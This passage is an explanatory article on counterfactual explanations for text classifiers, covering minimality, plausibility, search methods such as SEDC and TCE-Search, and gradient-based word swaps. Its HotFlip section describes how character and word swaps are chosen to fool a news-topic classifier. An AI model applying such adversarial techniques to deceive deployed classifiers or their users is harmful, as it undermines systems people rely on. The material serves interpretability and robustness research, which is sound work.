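# Why minimal counterfactual edits become unrealistic for long texts

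## What a counterfactual explanation of a text classifier is

A counterfactual explanation of a text classifier is an altered version of a text that the classifier puts in a different class. A person can compare it with the original to see what the decision depended on. Researchers generally want the alteration to be as small as possible, which is reasonable for short texts but difficult for long ones.

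In a 25-word review on the film site IMDb, the writer calls a film "terrible" and "pure trash", and reports being "still screwed up from it" some 17 years later. A classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels the review negative with a probability of 99.94%. A counterfactual explanation shows how the review would have had to differ for the label to be positive. *CEval* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) compares several such explanations for this review. The editing program MiCE changed two of the 25 words, replacing "terrible" with "pretty" and "trash" with "genius". The same classifier labels the edited review positive with a probability of 99.92%.

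A review of about 230 words, an ordinary length for IMDb, might sketch the plot of a heist film, complain that the first hour drags, praise one supporting actor, call the dialogue wooden and the music too loud, mention a friend who fell asleep, and end with "3 out of 10". The classifier labels this review negative too. But if an editor changes "drags" to "flies", the complaints about the dialogue and music, the sleeping friend and the rating all remain. It isn't obvious what the smallest change that would flip the label is, or whether a small one exists.

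### What the classifier computes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here positive and negative. The explained classifier is the one whose decision someone wants to understand. The term distinguishes it from the second model that often writes the edits.

The explained classifier doesn't work on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one: a vector of several hundred real numbers that represents the token inside the model. The model then combines these vectors, layer by layer, into a raw score, the logit. With two classes a single logit *z* is enough. Above zero the label is positive, below zero it is negative, and a standard formula turns the score into a probability:

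P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Inverting the formula gives a logit of about −7.4 for the original 25-word review and about +7.1 for MiCE's version. The margin is the distance between the logit and zero, where the label changes, so the original had a margin of about 7.4. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs whose logit is exactly zero, and a counterfactual explanation lies on the other side of it from the original. MiCE's two replacements moved the logit by about 14.5, roughly twice what the label change required, so one replacement might have been enough.

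### Why people ask "why this and not that?"

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions about people. In its example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 a year, but would have offered it if the applicant had earned £45,000. Such an explanation gives the result when one or more inputs change and the others stay constant. The applicant learns something true about the bank's model without anyone having to describe its internals, which may involve millions of variables.

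Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change next time. Learning what to change matters less for a film review, because reviewers don't rewrite their reviews to get a different classification. With text, the main use is finding out what the classifier depends on, including things it shouldn't.

Counterfactual explanations suit the way people explain things to each other. Somebody who asks why an event happened usually has an alternative in mind, which philosophers call the foil, and a good answer depends on what the foil is. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), saying that Elmo drank water because he was thirsty explains why he didn't drink nothing, but not why he didn't drink tea. *Explainable AI* (2017) summarises the philosopher Peter Lipton's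 argument that questions with a foil are often easier to answer than a plain "why?", because one needs only the difference between the two cases and can ignore every cause they share.

For a sentiment classifier, the foil is the other label. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, built MiCE around this idea. They object that the more common explanations, which highlight the words that supported a prediction, don't specify the foil. A highlight on "trash" shows that the word counted, but not what would have had to replace it for the classifier to predict the other label.

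### Validity, minimality and plausibility

An edit is valid if it changes the label that the classifier being explained assigns to the text. The usual measure of validity is the flip rate, the share of inputs for which a method produces a valid edit. A method that produces valid edits for 90 out of 100 reviews has a flip rate of 0.9.

Validity alone is easy to achieve, because anyone can change a bad review's classification by replacing the review with a glowing one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with house prices. Language models predicted whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million, then were asked to edit the description so that their own prediction would change. An edit that a model writes to explain its own classification is called a self-generated counterfactual. When the target was the higher price,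 OpenAI's o3 answered in 46% of cases with the biggest house the data allowed, which had four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This changes the prediction but doesn't show the user where the decision boundary lies between the two houses.

Hence minimality, the demand that the edit change as little as possible. For text, the standard measure starts from the word-level Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing by the number of words in the original gives a figure that researchers can compare across texts. An example from Robeer, Bex and Feelders (2021), in *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals*, is short enough to do by hand:

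- The original is "I loved how the police helped me solve my case", which has ten words and a positive label.
- Replacing "loved" with "hated" is one substitution, so the distance is 1/10 = 0.1.
- Ending the sentence with "solve nothing" takes one deletion ("my") and one substitution ("case" to "nothing"), so the distance is 2/10 = 0.2.

Robeer and colleagues list both of these as realistic edits and contrast them with strings such as "how the police helped me solve my" and "I how the solve case", which also carry a negative label in their illustration. An older approach produces such strings by deleting words until the label changes. A classifier will output a label for any string, but its output on garbled text is poor evidence of how it treats sentences that people write.

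An edited text is plausible if a person could have written it, judging by both its grammar and its overall sense. Robeer and colleagues count a text as realistic if nobody could tell it apart from the other texts in its dataset, so a text that is realistic as a tweet may not be realistic as a film review. To test this, they showed 196 native English speakers pairs of edited texts and asked which was more natural.

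Panels of readers cost money, so most researchers use a language model as a stand-in. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts each token *t* from the tokens before it, averaged over the *n* tokens of the text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 40 means the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. Lower is supposed to be better. Ross and colleagues instead use a ratio. They hide each token in turn, have the language model T5 predict it, and average the loss (the penalty for bad predictions). They then divide the average for the edited text by the average for the original. A ratio of 1.0 means the edited text is as predictable as the original, which makes the measure fairer for reviews that were badly written to begin with.

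Neither number measures plausibility directly. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, IMDb reviews edited by the language model Llama 2 had an average perplexity of 41.3, against 47.2 for those edited by human experts. This probably doesn't mean that Llama 2's reviews read more like human writing, since perplexity is lower for predictable text. Because it is an average, perplexity can also miss a single sentence that clashes with the rest of a long review.

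Researchers have not yet settled on which metrics to use. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports flip rate and perplexity (from GPT-2, a 2019 model), but it assesses minimality by comparing embeddings of the whole text before and after the edit. This measures closeness in meaning, which is slightly awkward when the edit is meant to reverse an opinion. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for properties with the same name.

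The demands also compete with one another, as the 25-word review shows. MiCE's two substitutions give a distance of 0.08 but leave the writer "still screwed up" by a work of genius. The human experts also changed "screwed up" to "pumped up", for a distance of 0.12. That third change was necessary to make the review coherent, but not to change the classifier's prediction.

### Whose label has to change

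Counterfactual explanations are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the classifier errs while a human reader would keep the original label. Finding one can be mathematically the same as finding the other, since both require a nearby input with a different output. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) identifies two differences. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual explanation may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A counterfactual explanation should also be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

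Freiesleben returns to the loan example to illustrate this. Telling the applicant that she would have received the credit if she earned €5,000 more and had one fewer outstanding loan is an explanation. If she gets the credit by claiming two more pets than she owns, she has found an adversarial example.

Robeer and colleagues add that, in practice, a counterfactual explanation of a text classifier is useless unless people notice the change, whereas attackers want the change to go unnoticed.

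The categories overlap, though, as one of the realistic edits to the police sentence shows. It replaces only "police" with "men", but the label in the illustration turns negative. No human reader would think the writer had become unhappy, so the edit fits the definition of an adversarial example. It is also what someone checking the classifier would want to see, because it exposes a dependence on the word "police".

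*A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) says that a counterfactual should ideally change the human judgment along with the model's. That rule is sensible for producing good training examples, but it seems wrong for explanations, since it would exclude edits that show a classifier relying on the wrong thing. Robeer and colleagues take the other view, and deliberately did not ask their readers whether an edited text deserved its new label.

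In counterfactually augmented training data, an edit must change the text's true label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise IMDb reviews so that the opposite sentiment applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some workers added sarcastic quotation marks, and others changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Whether a revision succeeded did not depend on a classifier's prediction. The aim was to teach classifiers to ignore accidental cues such as genre. A small recurrent network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on revised ones.

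Human revisions of this kind are often also counterfactual explanations, but not always. Nguyen and colleagues ran them through their BERT classifier and found flip rates of 0.81 for crowd workers' revisions and 0.84 for experts'. In roughly one case in six, a person had reversed the opinion in the review but the classifier's label did not change.

### Three lengths of film review

Much of the evidence about counterfactual edits comes from three collections of film reviews that differ greatly in length. SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of single sentences averaging 19.2 words (Robeer and colleagues). IMDb reviews are about 230 tokens long (Ross and colleagues). The longest reviews are in ERASER, a benchmark for testing explanations of language classifiers (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). They come from an old internet newsgroup and vary widely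 in length, according to *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023).

| Collection | Average length | Edits at a normalised distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 19 words | 2 |
| IMDb | about 230 tokens | 23 |
| ERASER film reviews | 774 tokens (37 sentences) | 77 |

In the last column, a score of 0.1 corresponds to a two-word change in a sentence but 77 separate changes in an ERASER review, each of which has to fit with the text around it.

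Length makes the task harder for people too. Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth of IMDb reviews to keep the editing manageable, then drew 2,500 at random from the rest. They gave each review to two workers, who were told to avoid unnecessary changes. The positions the two workers edited overlapped by 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens, but by only 16.2% for reviews of just over 300 tokens.

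## Counterfactual search as an optimisation problem

Judging which of two workers' revisions of the same review is closer to the smallest possible edit requires a definition of "smallest" that doesn't depend on the editor. Such a definition usually comes from treating the task as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the input closest to the original among all inputs with the desired label.

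### The objective and its penalty form

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, write the problem like this:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

The original input is x, the candidate counterfactual is x′, the classifier being explained is f, and y′ is the label f must give x′. The distance d is zero for identical inputs and increases as they become more different. For the heist review, x is the full text and y′ is "positive". The condition after "subject to" ensures validity, and minimising the distance in front of it provides minimality. The formula leaves out plausibility, although McAleese and Keane list it among the properties of a good counterfactual.

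Wachter and colleagues use a version that ordinary machine-learning software can solve. Such software minimises a single number in small steps, so they replace the condition with a penalty for missing the target:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this version f(x′) is a number, such as a score or a probability, and y′ is its target. The squared term is zero when the prediction hits the target. The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily a miss weighs against distance, and maximising over λ makes the penalty for any miss arbitrarily large, which restores the original condition. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, increase λ, and repeat until the prediction is close enough. They also run the search from several random starting points, because it can get stuck in a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

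Their distance adds up the changes to the individual features:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here xₖ is the value of feature k, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the change counts. MADₖ is the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies. If five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000. The deviations from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £60,000, and their median, the MAD, is £10,000. Dividing by the MAD puts different features on a common scale, and one very rich applicant hardly affects the MAD.

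### A loan decision with two features

Suppose a bank computes a score from income and debt, both in thousands of pounds, and lends at 0.5 or above:

f = 0.2 + 0.02 · income − 0.03 · debt

An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores 0.2. Let the MAD be 10 for income and 4 for debt. Three of the ways to reach 0.5 are:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 45 | 15/10 = 1.5 |
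| Debt from 20 to 10 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| Income to 37.5 and debt to 15 | 0.75 + 1.25 = 2.0 |

The first is the optimum, and it gives the explanation "With an income of £45,000, you would have got the loan." In the penalty form, the answer approaches £45,000 as λ grows. At λ = 5 the best choice is to change nothing, at λ = 100 it is an income of £43,750, and at λ = 1,000 it is £44,875.

The optimum changes only one feature because the distance is a sum of absolute changes, called an L1 distance. If the distance were a sum of squared changes, two medium changes would give a smaller distance than one large one, and the optimum would be an income of about £41,000 and a debt of about £17,350. Wachter and colleagues chose L1 partly because an explanation that mentions few features is easier to understand.

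They illustrate the effect of these choices with data about law students, using a small neural network that predicts first-year grades from a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. With unscaled squared distances, one counterfactual raised a grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, and another lowered one to −1.6. With the scaled L1 distance, the grade averages didn't change, and the explanations took the form "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

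The race variable can only be 0 or 1, but the optimiser returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search twice, once with the variable fixed at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the result closer to the original data point.

Two runs are enough to test one yes-or-no variable, but a text consists entirely of such variables. *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2023) describes a text as a grid with a row for every word in the vocabulary and a column for every position, where a 1 marks the word in that position. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the grid for a 230-token review has 6.9 million cells, of which 230 contain a 1. A position can't hold 0.3 of "drags" and 0.7 of "flies", so gradient-based search, which moves in small steps, can't be applied directly.

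### Distance and plausibility for text

The rest of the formula does carry over, but each term needs a new meaning. Wang and colleagues give a general penalty form for text, to which researchers can append terms for other requirements. With one such term for plausibility, it is:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ · ℓ(f(x′), y′) + μ · p(x′)

The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the target label, p measures how implausible the text is (for instance by its perplexity), and μ is another weight.

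The obvious choice for d is the word-level edit distance, either as a plain count or divided by the length of the original. If the only other requirement is that the label changes, dividing by length doesn't affect how the candidate edits to a given review are ranked, because every distance is divided by the same number. It does matter in the penalty form, where distance is weighed against the other terms. One replacement adds 1/20 to the normalised distance in a 20-word sentence but only 1/230 in a 230-word review, so with the same λ and μ, an edit to the review can include more than eleven times as many replacements for the same penalty. A plain count has the opposite drawback, since it penalises long reviews more even when the proportion of changed words is the same.

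The loan example had no plausibility term and hardly needed one, because most combinations of income and debt describe a possible applicant. A search over reviews needs one more, since most strings of words don't form a possible review. Wachter and colleagues warned of a similar problem with images, where tiny changes that flip a classifier's output seem to produce pictures slightly outside the range of real ones. They wrote that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original.

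Even among grammatical texts, the smallest edit may be one that no author would make. Suppose two edits to the heist review both flip the label. One changes "drags" to "flies" and the rating from 3 to 9, but leaves the other complaints unchanged. The other changes twelve words and turns every complaint into praise. Their normalised distances are 2/230 = 0.009 and 12/230 = 0.052, so the first is a much better solution to the optimisation problem.

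Without a plausibility term, the optimum never contains a replacement that could be undone without losing the new label, because undoing it would give a valid edit with a smaller distance. The optimum therefore includes a change that makes the text consistent only if the new label also depends on that change. In the 25-word review, replacing "screwed up" with "pumped up" only makes the text consistent, so the optimum leaves it out.

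A plausibility term could make such repairs worthwhile, but these terms are usually averages over tokens. Suppose a language model's average loss on a text is 3.5 per token, and a contradiction raises the loss on one token by 8. The average rises by 0.4, or 11%, in a 20-token sentence, but by only about 0.035, or 1%, in a 230-token review. The other terms can easily outweigh an increase that small.

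### How many edits there are

A program could, in principle, find the optimum by trying every edit. For edits that replace exactly k of n tokens, with a vocabulary of V, the number of candidates is:

C(n, k) · (V − 1)^k

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the k positions, and each chosen position can take any of the V − 1 other tokens. The formula leaves out insertions and deletions, so it undercounts the possible edits.

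With a vocabulary of V = 30,000 tokens, replacing 3 tokens in a 20-token sentence allows 1,140 choices of position and about 3 × 10^16 edits. At a million classifier calls per second, checking them all would take almost a thousand years. Replacing 12 tokens in a 230-token review allows about 2 × 10^73 edits, even though it changes only about 5% of the text, compared with 15% for the sentence.

Considering only sensible replacements makes an exhaustive search feasible for the sentence but not for the review. If a language model proposes ten candidates for each position, the sentence has about 1.1 million possible edits, while the review still has about 3 × 10^31. Most of the remaining difficulty is in choosing the positions. There are about 3 × 10^19 ways to pick 12 out of 230, which is more than the number of three-token edits of the short sentence with the full vocabulary.

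Delaunay and colleagues deal with this by sampling. Their two methods collect similar words with the same part of speech for each position. They then make 2,000 copies of the text with one random replacement each. If none of these flips the label, they make 2,000 copies with two replacements, and so on. This tends to find small edits when they are common. But 2,000 samples can't rule out a smaller edit in a long review, where ten candidates per position give 2,300 single-word edits.

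### Smallest edits and irreducible edits

Researchers call an edit "minimal" in two easily confused senses. An edit is smallest if no valid edit makes fewer changes. It is irreducible if undoing any of its changes, singly or together, restores the original label. Every smallest edit is irreducible, but an irreducible edit can be much larger than the smallest one.

An edit can be irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of it would flip the label, without being the smallest edit that does. Suppose a review has a logit of −4, and each word contributes a fixed amount to it: "wooden" −3, "drags" −2, "loud" −1.5 and "asleep" −1, with the remaining words adding up to +3.5. Deleting "wooden" and "drags" raises the logit by 5 and flips the label, which no single deletion could do. Deleting "drags", "loud" and "asleep" raises it by 4.5 and also flips the label. This second edit is irreducible because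 deleting any two of its three words would not be enough, but it is one word larger than the first.

It is also much harder to verify that an edit is the smallest than that it is irreducible. Confirming that a 12-token edit is irreducible requires testing every way of keeping only some of the changes, which takes 2^12 − 2 = 4,094 classifier calls. Confirming that it is the smallest edit of a 230-token review requires ruling out about 3 × 10^67 edits with 11 or fewer replacements. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, note that the literature uses "minimal" in different senses, and adopt irreducibility as the original meaning.

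### Removing words from a document

*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) shrinks the search by allowing only deletions. An explanation is a set of words from the document such that removing all of them changes the label, but removing only some of them doesn't. Nothing replaces the deleted words, so there is no vocabulary to search.

Trying all combinations of deletions still takes too long for anything but very short texts, so Martens and Provost wrote a heuristic search called SEDC:

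1. Remove each word of the document in turn and record the classifier's new score. If one removal changes the label, that word is an explanation.
2. Take the word whose removal moved the score furthest towards the other class, and try removing it together with each of the remaining words.
3. Record any combination that changes the label, and skip larger combinations that contain it.
4. Continue from whichever unsuccessful combination has moved the score furthest so far, for up to 30 rounds.

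For a review with 150 distinct words, this takes at most about 4,600 classifier calls.

Martens and Provost prove that, for a linear classifier with two classes, no explanation is smaller than the first one SEDC finds. In a linear classifier, each word contributes a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other words, as in the heist example. Removing the words with the k largest contributions therefore moves the score further than removing any other k words. The proof doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers such as BERT, where the effect of a word depends on its neighbours. For these classifiers, an extra step that tests whether part of the explanation is sufficient can guarantee that the explanation is irreducible, but not that it is the smallest. Martens and Provost also tried swapping words in finished explanations for a smaller number of other words. This saved one word in fewer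 than 1% of cases and took up to two hours per explanation. The result is mildly reassuring about SEDC, but they tried at most 5,000 combinations of swaps, so they can't have ruled out many smaller explanations.

SEDC was tested on classifiers that identify web pages with adult content so that advertisers can avoid them. With a limit of 30 words, it found an explanation for 84% of pages under a linear classifier, and the smallest explanation averaged 15.1 words. Under a nonlinear classifier, the figures were 82% and 11.1 words. The number of removals needed varied widely between pages. One page with 89 distinct words needed only four, while another with 180 needed 35, including "you", "these", "if" and "are". A list of 35 words may help an engineer, but removing them all is hardly a small change to the page.

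Deletion also suits the adult-content task better than it suits film reviews. A page without adult words belongs to the other class by default, and Martens and Provost focus on explaining why a page is not in the default class. A film review without complaints isn't necessarily positive. If SEDC deletes the complaints from the heist review, a plot summary and some praise for one actor remain, and the label depends on how the classifier treats them.

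The method is also limited because it treats a text as a set of words, ignoring order and grammar. It can't distinguish "not good, just bad" from "not bad, just good", which contain the same words. Removing a word removes every occurrence of it, so a review that includes "too loud" and "too long" loses both instances of "too". The result is a list of words, not an edited review that someone could read beside the original. For this reason, Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, don't count it as a counterfactual explanation in the usual sense.

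Goethals and colleagues, who include one of the two inventors of SEDC, agree that a set of tokens isn't a good basis for explaining language models. Their newer method looks for the parts of a prompt that cause a model's output to have some property, such as negative sentiment. It replaces parts of the prompt, which can be whole sentences, with underscores and keeps the rest in order. Larger units make the search far easier. A 230-token film review with sentences of about 21 tokens has 11 sentences and only 2,048 possible sets of sentences to mask, so a program can test them all and prove which explanation is smallest. In the sentiment case study, explanations averaged about 2.2 sentences. In such a review that would be about 46 tokens, so an explanation with few units can still contain many words.

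### Best-first search with TCE-Search

Gilo and Markovitch keep the full objective, with replacements, insertions and deletions, but look for good solutions without checking every candidate. Their program, TCE-Search, treats each version of the text as a state and moves between states by changing a word. It starts from the original and stops when the classifier gives the target label a high enough probability, normally above 0.5. Replacements come from a language model trained on texts of the target class, from lists of words that are unusually common in that class, and, for sentiment, from a dictionary of antonyms.

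At each step the program expands the most promising text found so far, the one with the lowest value of:

(1 − w) · g + w · h

The cost g is the distance from the original. The heuristic h estimates how far the text still is from the target. It is 1 when the target label's probability is 0 and falls to 0 when the probability reaches the threshold. The weight w starts at 1, so the first search is only for a label change. The program then halves w, so that distance counts for more, and searches again. It repeats this until time runs out and keeps the best result.

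Text length affects this balance. Suppose one candidate has a single replacement and a target probability of 0.2, so h = 0.6, while another has three replacements and a probability of 0.4, so h = 0.2. In a 20-word sentence, g is 0.05 for the first and 0.15 for the second, and the first candidate moves ahead after three halvings of w, at 1/8. In a 230-word review, it moves ahead only after six halvings, at 1/64.

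Some best-first searches guarantee an optimal solution, but only if the heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance to the target. Here h measures the classifier's confidence, not the number of edits still needed, so it can easily overestimate that distance. A text with h = 0.6 might be one word away from the target. Gilo and Markovitch acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold. The program doesn't check for irreducibility either.

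To keep edits plausible, TCE-Search discards any candidate whose language-model loss is more than 1.5 times that of the original. This removes the worst candidates but leaves some odd ones, such as "company apparently is going to spend a little longer at no. 1", which the program produced when turning a sports headline about Illinois into business news. Gilo and Markovitch also asked people to rate 50 film-review sentences and their edited versions from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 3.66 and the edited versions 3.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the question was whether each text was a movie review, so a review that contradicted itself could still score well.

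Longer texts need a separate procedure, because the number of possible next steps grows with the number of words. The program ranks the sentences by how much deleting each one would raise the probability of the target label. It then edits the top-ranked sentence until that sentence, classified on its own, gets the target label. If the whole text doesn't now get it too, the program moves on to the next sentence. This makes the search manageable, but no step compares an edited sentence with the original ones around it.

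The average normalised edit distances show how much harder longer texts are:

| Texts | Single sentences only | All lengths |
|---|---|---|
| SST film-review sentences | 0.085 | 0.088 |
| Tweets about airlines | 0.174 | 0.153 |
| Amazon video-game reviews | 0.229 | 0.398 |
| Yelp business reviews | 0.148 | 0.426 |

These figures are shares of words changed, so they already account for length. If edits grew in proportion to length, the two columns would be about the same, as they are for film-review sentences and tweets. For Yelp reviews, the share nearly triples. Part of the increase may come from failed searches. When a search fails, TCE-Search uses the closest training text with the target label, which can differ from the original in almost every word.

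The choice of distance also affects which method makes the smaller change. On Yelp reviews of up to 256 words, with a stronger classifier, Gilo and Markovitch report an average edit distance of 0.56 for TCE-Search and 0.27 for MiCE. When they instead measured changes to grammatical structure, and set TCE-Search to minimise those changes, TCE-Search scored 0.12 and MiCE 0.35.

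## Why gradients cannot choose words directly, and the methods that work around it

SEDC and TCE-Search run the classifier on every edit they test, which is slow when a review has millions of possible edits. If the classifier is a neural network whose internals are accessible, a program can also compute a gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in each input number. Computing it for all the input numbers at once takes about as long as a few classifier runs. This is very useful for loan data, where a small change to an input can be realistic, such as a £100 rise in income. But a text classifier's input numbers are embeddings, and most changes to an embedding don't correspond to any change of words.

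### One step of gradient descent

Suppose a review consists of the sentence "The plot drags", and a program tries to make its label positive by changing the last word. To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding have two numbers, x₁ and x₂, instead of several hundred. The classifier's logit is

z = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1

where −1 is the contribution of the other words. Four words in the vocabulary fit the sentence:

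| Last word | Embedding | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| drags | (−1.0, 0.5) | −2.5 |
| lingers | (−0.3, 1.4) | −0.2 |
| moves | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 |
| flies | (1.5, 1.0) | +3.0 |

The program minimises the loss L = −log P(positive), which approaches zero as the classifier becomes sure of the positive label. With "drags", P(positive) is 0.076, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is

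∇L = −(1 − P) · (2, 1) = (−1.85, −0.92)

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size from the current embedding. With a step size of 0.25, the embedding moves from (−1.0, 0.5) to (−0.54, 0.73), and the logit rises from −2.5 to −1.3. The classifier can process the new vector, but no word has that embedding.

The program can't differentiate the loss with respect to the word itself, because the model identifies each token by its row number in a table of embeddings. If "drags" is row 4,812, the loss is undefined at row 4,812.01, and row 4,813 may hold an unrelated word.

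An obvious repair is to replace the updated vector with the nearest word's embedding. Whether that works depends on the step size:

| Step size | Updated vector | Its logit | Nearest word | Logit with that word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (−0.54, 0.73) | −1.3 | drags | −2.5 |
| 0.6 | (0.11, 1.05) | +0.3 | lingers | −0.2 |
| 1.0 | (0.85, 1.42) | +2.1 | flies | +3.0 |

After the smallest step, the nearest word is still "drags", so the repair undoes the change. The next step starts from the same place with the same gradient, so the program stays stuck on "drags". The middle step produces a vector with a positive label, but the word nearest to it has a negative label. The largest step succeeds, partly because this toy logit is a linear function of the embedding. In a real classifier, the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point and may be quite different by the time a step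 reaches another word.

Both problems occur with real embeddings. *EmbedGrad* (2025) optimises the embeddings of a prompt to improve a language model's answers. The vocabulary token most similar to each optimised embedding was always the original token. The paper presents this as an advantage because the prompt keeps its meaning, but a counterfactual explanation needs different words. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) describes the opposite problem, which arose in a search for inputs that strongly activate parts of BERT. Optimising embeddings without restrictions can produce vectors that are "nowhere close to any token".

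### HotFlip: estimating swaps from one gradient

A program can also use the gradient only to rank real swaps, without ever moving to a point between words. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate how much the loss will change when one token replaces another:

ΔL ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

The dot means multiplying the matching components and adding the results. Replacing "drags" with "flies" changes the embedding by (2.5, 0.5), so the estimated change in loss is 2.5 × (−1.85) + 0.5 × (−0.92) = −5.1. The estimates for "moves" and "lingers" are −2.8 and −2.1. The actual changes are −2.5 for "flies", −2.1 for "moves" and −1.8 for "lingers", so the estimates rank the words correctly but overestimate all three drops. A drop of 5.1 is impossible, since the loss starts at 2.6 and can't fall below zero. The estimates are too large because they extend the slope at "drags" in a straight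 line, whereas the real loss flattens out.

The method takes little compute because it uses the same gradient to score every possible single-token replacement. Even a 230-token review needs only one run of the classifier and one gradient computation.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip to create adversarial examples, mostly by changing single characters. Their classifier sorted news articles into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's 100th birthday changed its predicted topic from world news to science and technology. HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when the classifier had to assign the wrong label a confidence of at least 0.9. With the threshold at 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. People's median accuracy at recognising the topics fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

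To swap whole words without changing the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues had to add rules to HotFlip. A replacement had to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, and common function words could not be replaced. Under these rules, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps in the SST test set, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. A counterfactual explanation is allowed to change "good" to "bad", so it doesn't need these rules. But without them, HotFlip can choose implausible replacements, because its score reflects only the effect on the classifier.

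#### Combining several swaps

The estimates become less reliable when several swaps are made together. Suppose a classifier gives "not good" a logit of −2, "very good" +3, "not bad" +1 and "very bad" −4. Starting from "not good", changing "not" to "very" raises the logit by 5, and changing "good" to "bad" raises it by 3. Adding these effects predicts a rise of 8, but making both changes lowers the logit by 2, so the prediction would be wrong even if the estimate for each swap were perfect.

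More generally, let δᵢ be the change in the embedding at position i and gᵢ the gradient there. A more accurate approximation of the new loss is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ · δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢᵀ Hᵢⱼ δⱼ

where Hᵢⱼ describes how the gradient at position i changes when the embedding at position j does. HotFlip's formula includes the single sum and leaves out the double one. With *k* swaps the single sum has *k* terms and the double sum has *k*². Many of the omitted terms may be close to zero or cancel out, so the error needn't grow as fast as their number. But nothing in the method keeps it small.

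HotFlip deals with part of this by recomputing the gradient after each swap. For three swaps, the score is

score = ΔL₁ (at x₀) + ΔL₂ (at x₁) + ΔL₃ (at x₂)

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ the text after one swap and x₂ the text after two. After "not" has become "very", the new gradient can show that "bad" would no longer help. The program uses beam search, which means that it keeps a fixed number of the best partial edits at each step and extends all of them. With a beam of 10, twelve swaps take around 120 gradient computations, a trivial number compared with the possible edits.

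To train a more robust classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues generated adversarial examples with a faster search that applied all the best swaps from the first gradient at once. After this training, the step-by-step search still fooled the classifier on 69% of articles, down from 98%. They attribute the remaining weakness mainly to the difference between the two searches, because the step-by-step search is strictly stronger.

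### Relaxed tokens: optimising mixtures of words

Another workaround allows exactly what a real text forbids, a position that holds 0.3 of "drags" and 0.7 of "flies". Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, replace each token with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The classifier then receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

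e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ · e(j)

Here πᵢⱼ is the probability of word j at position i. These probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so gradient descent works on them. If one word has probability 1, the average is that word's ordinary embedding.

A mixture is only useful if it eventually becomes a word. The Gumbel-softmax method encourages this by adding random noise gᵢⱼ to an adjustable score Θᵢⱼ for each word and dividing by a temperature T:

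πᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ) / T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ) / T)

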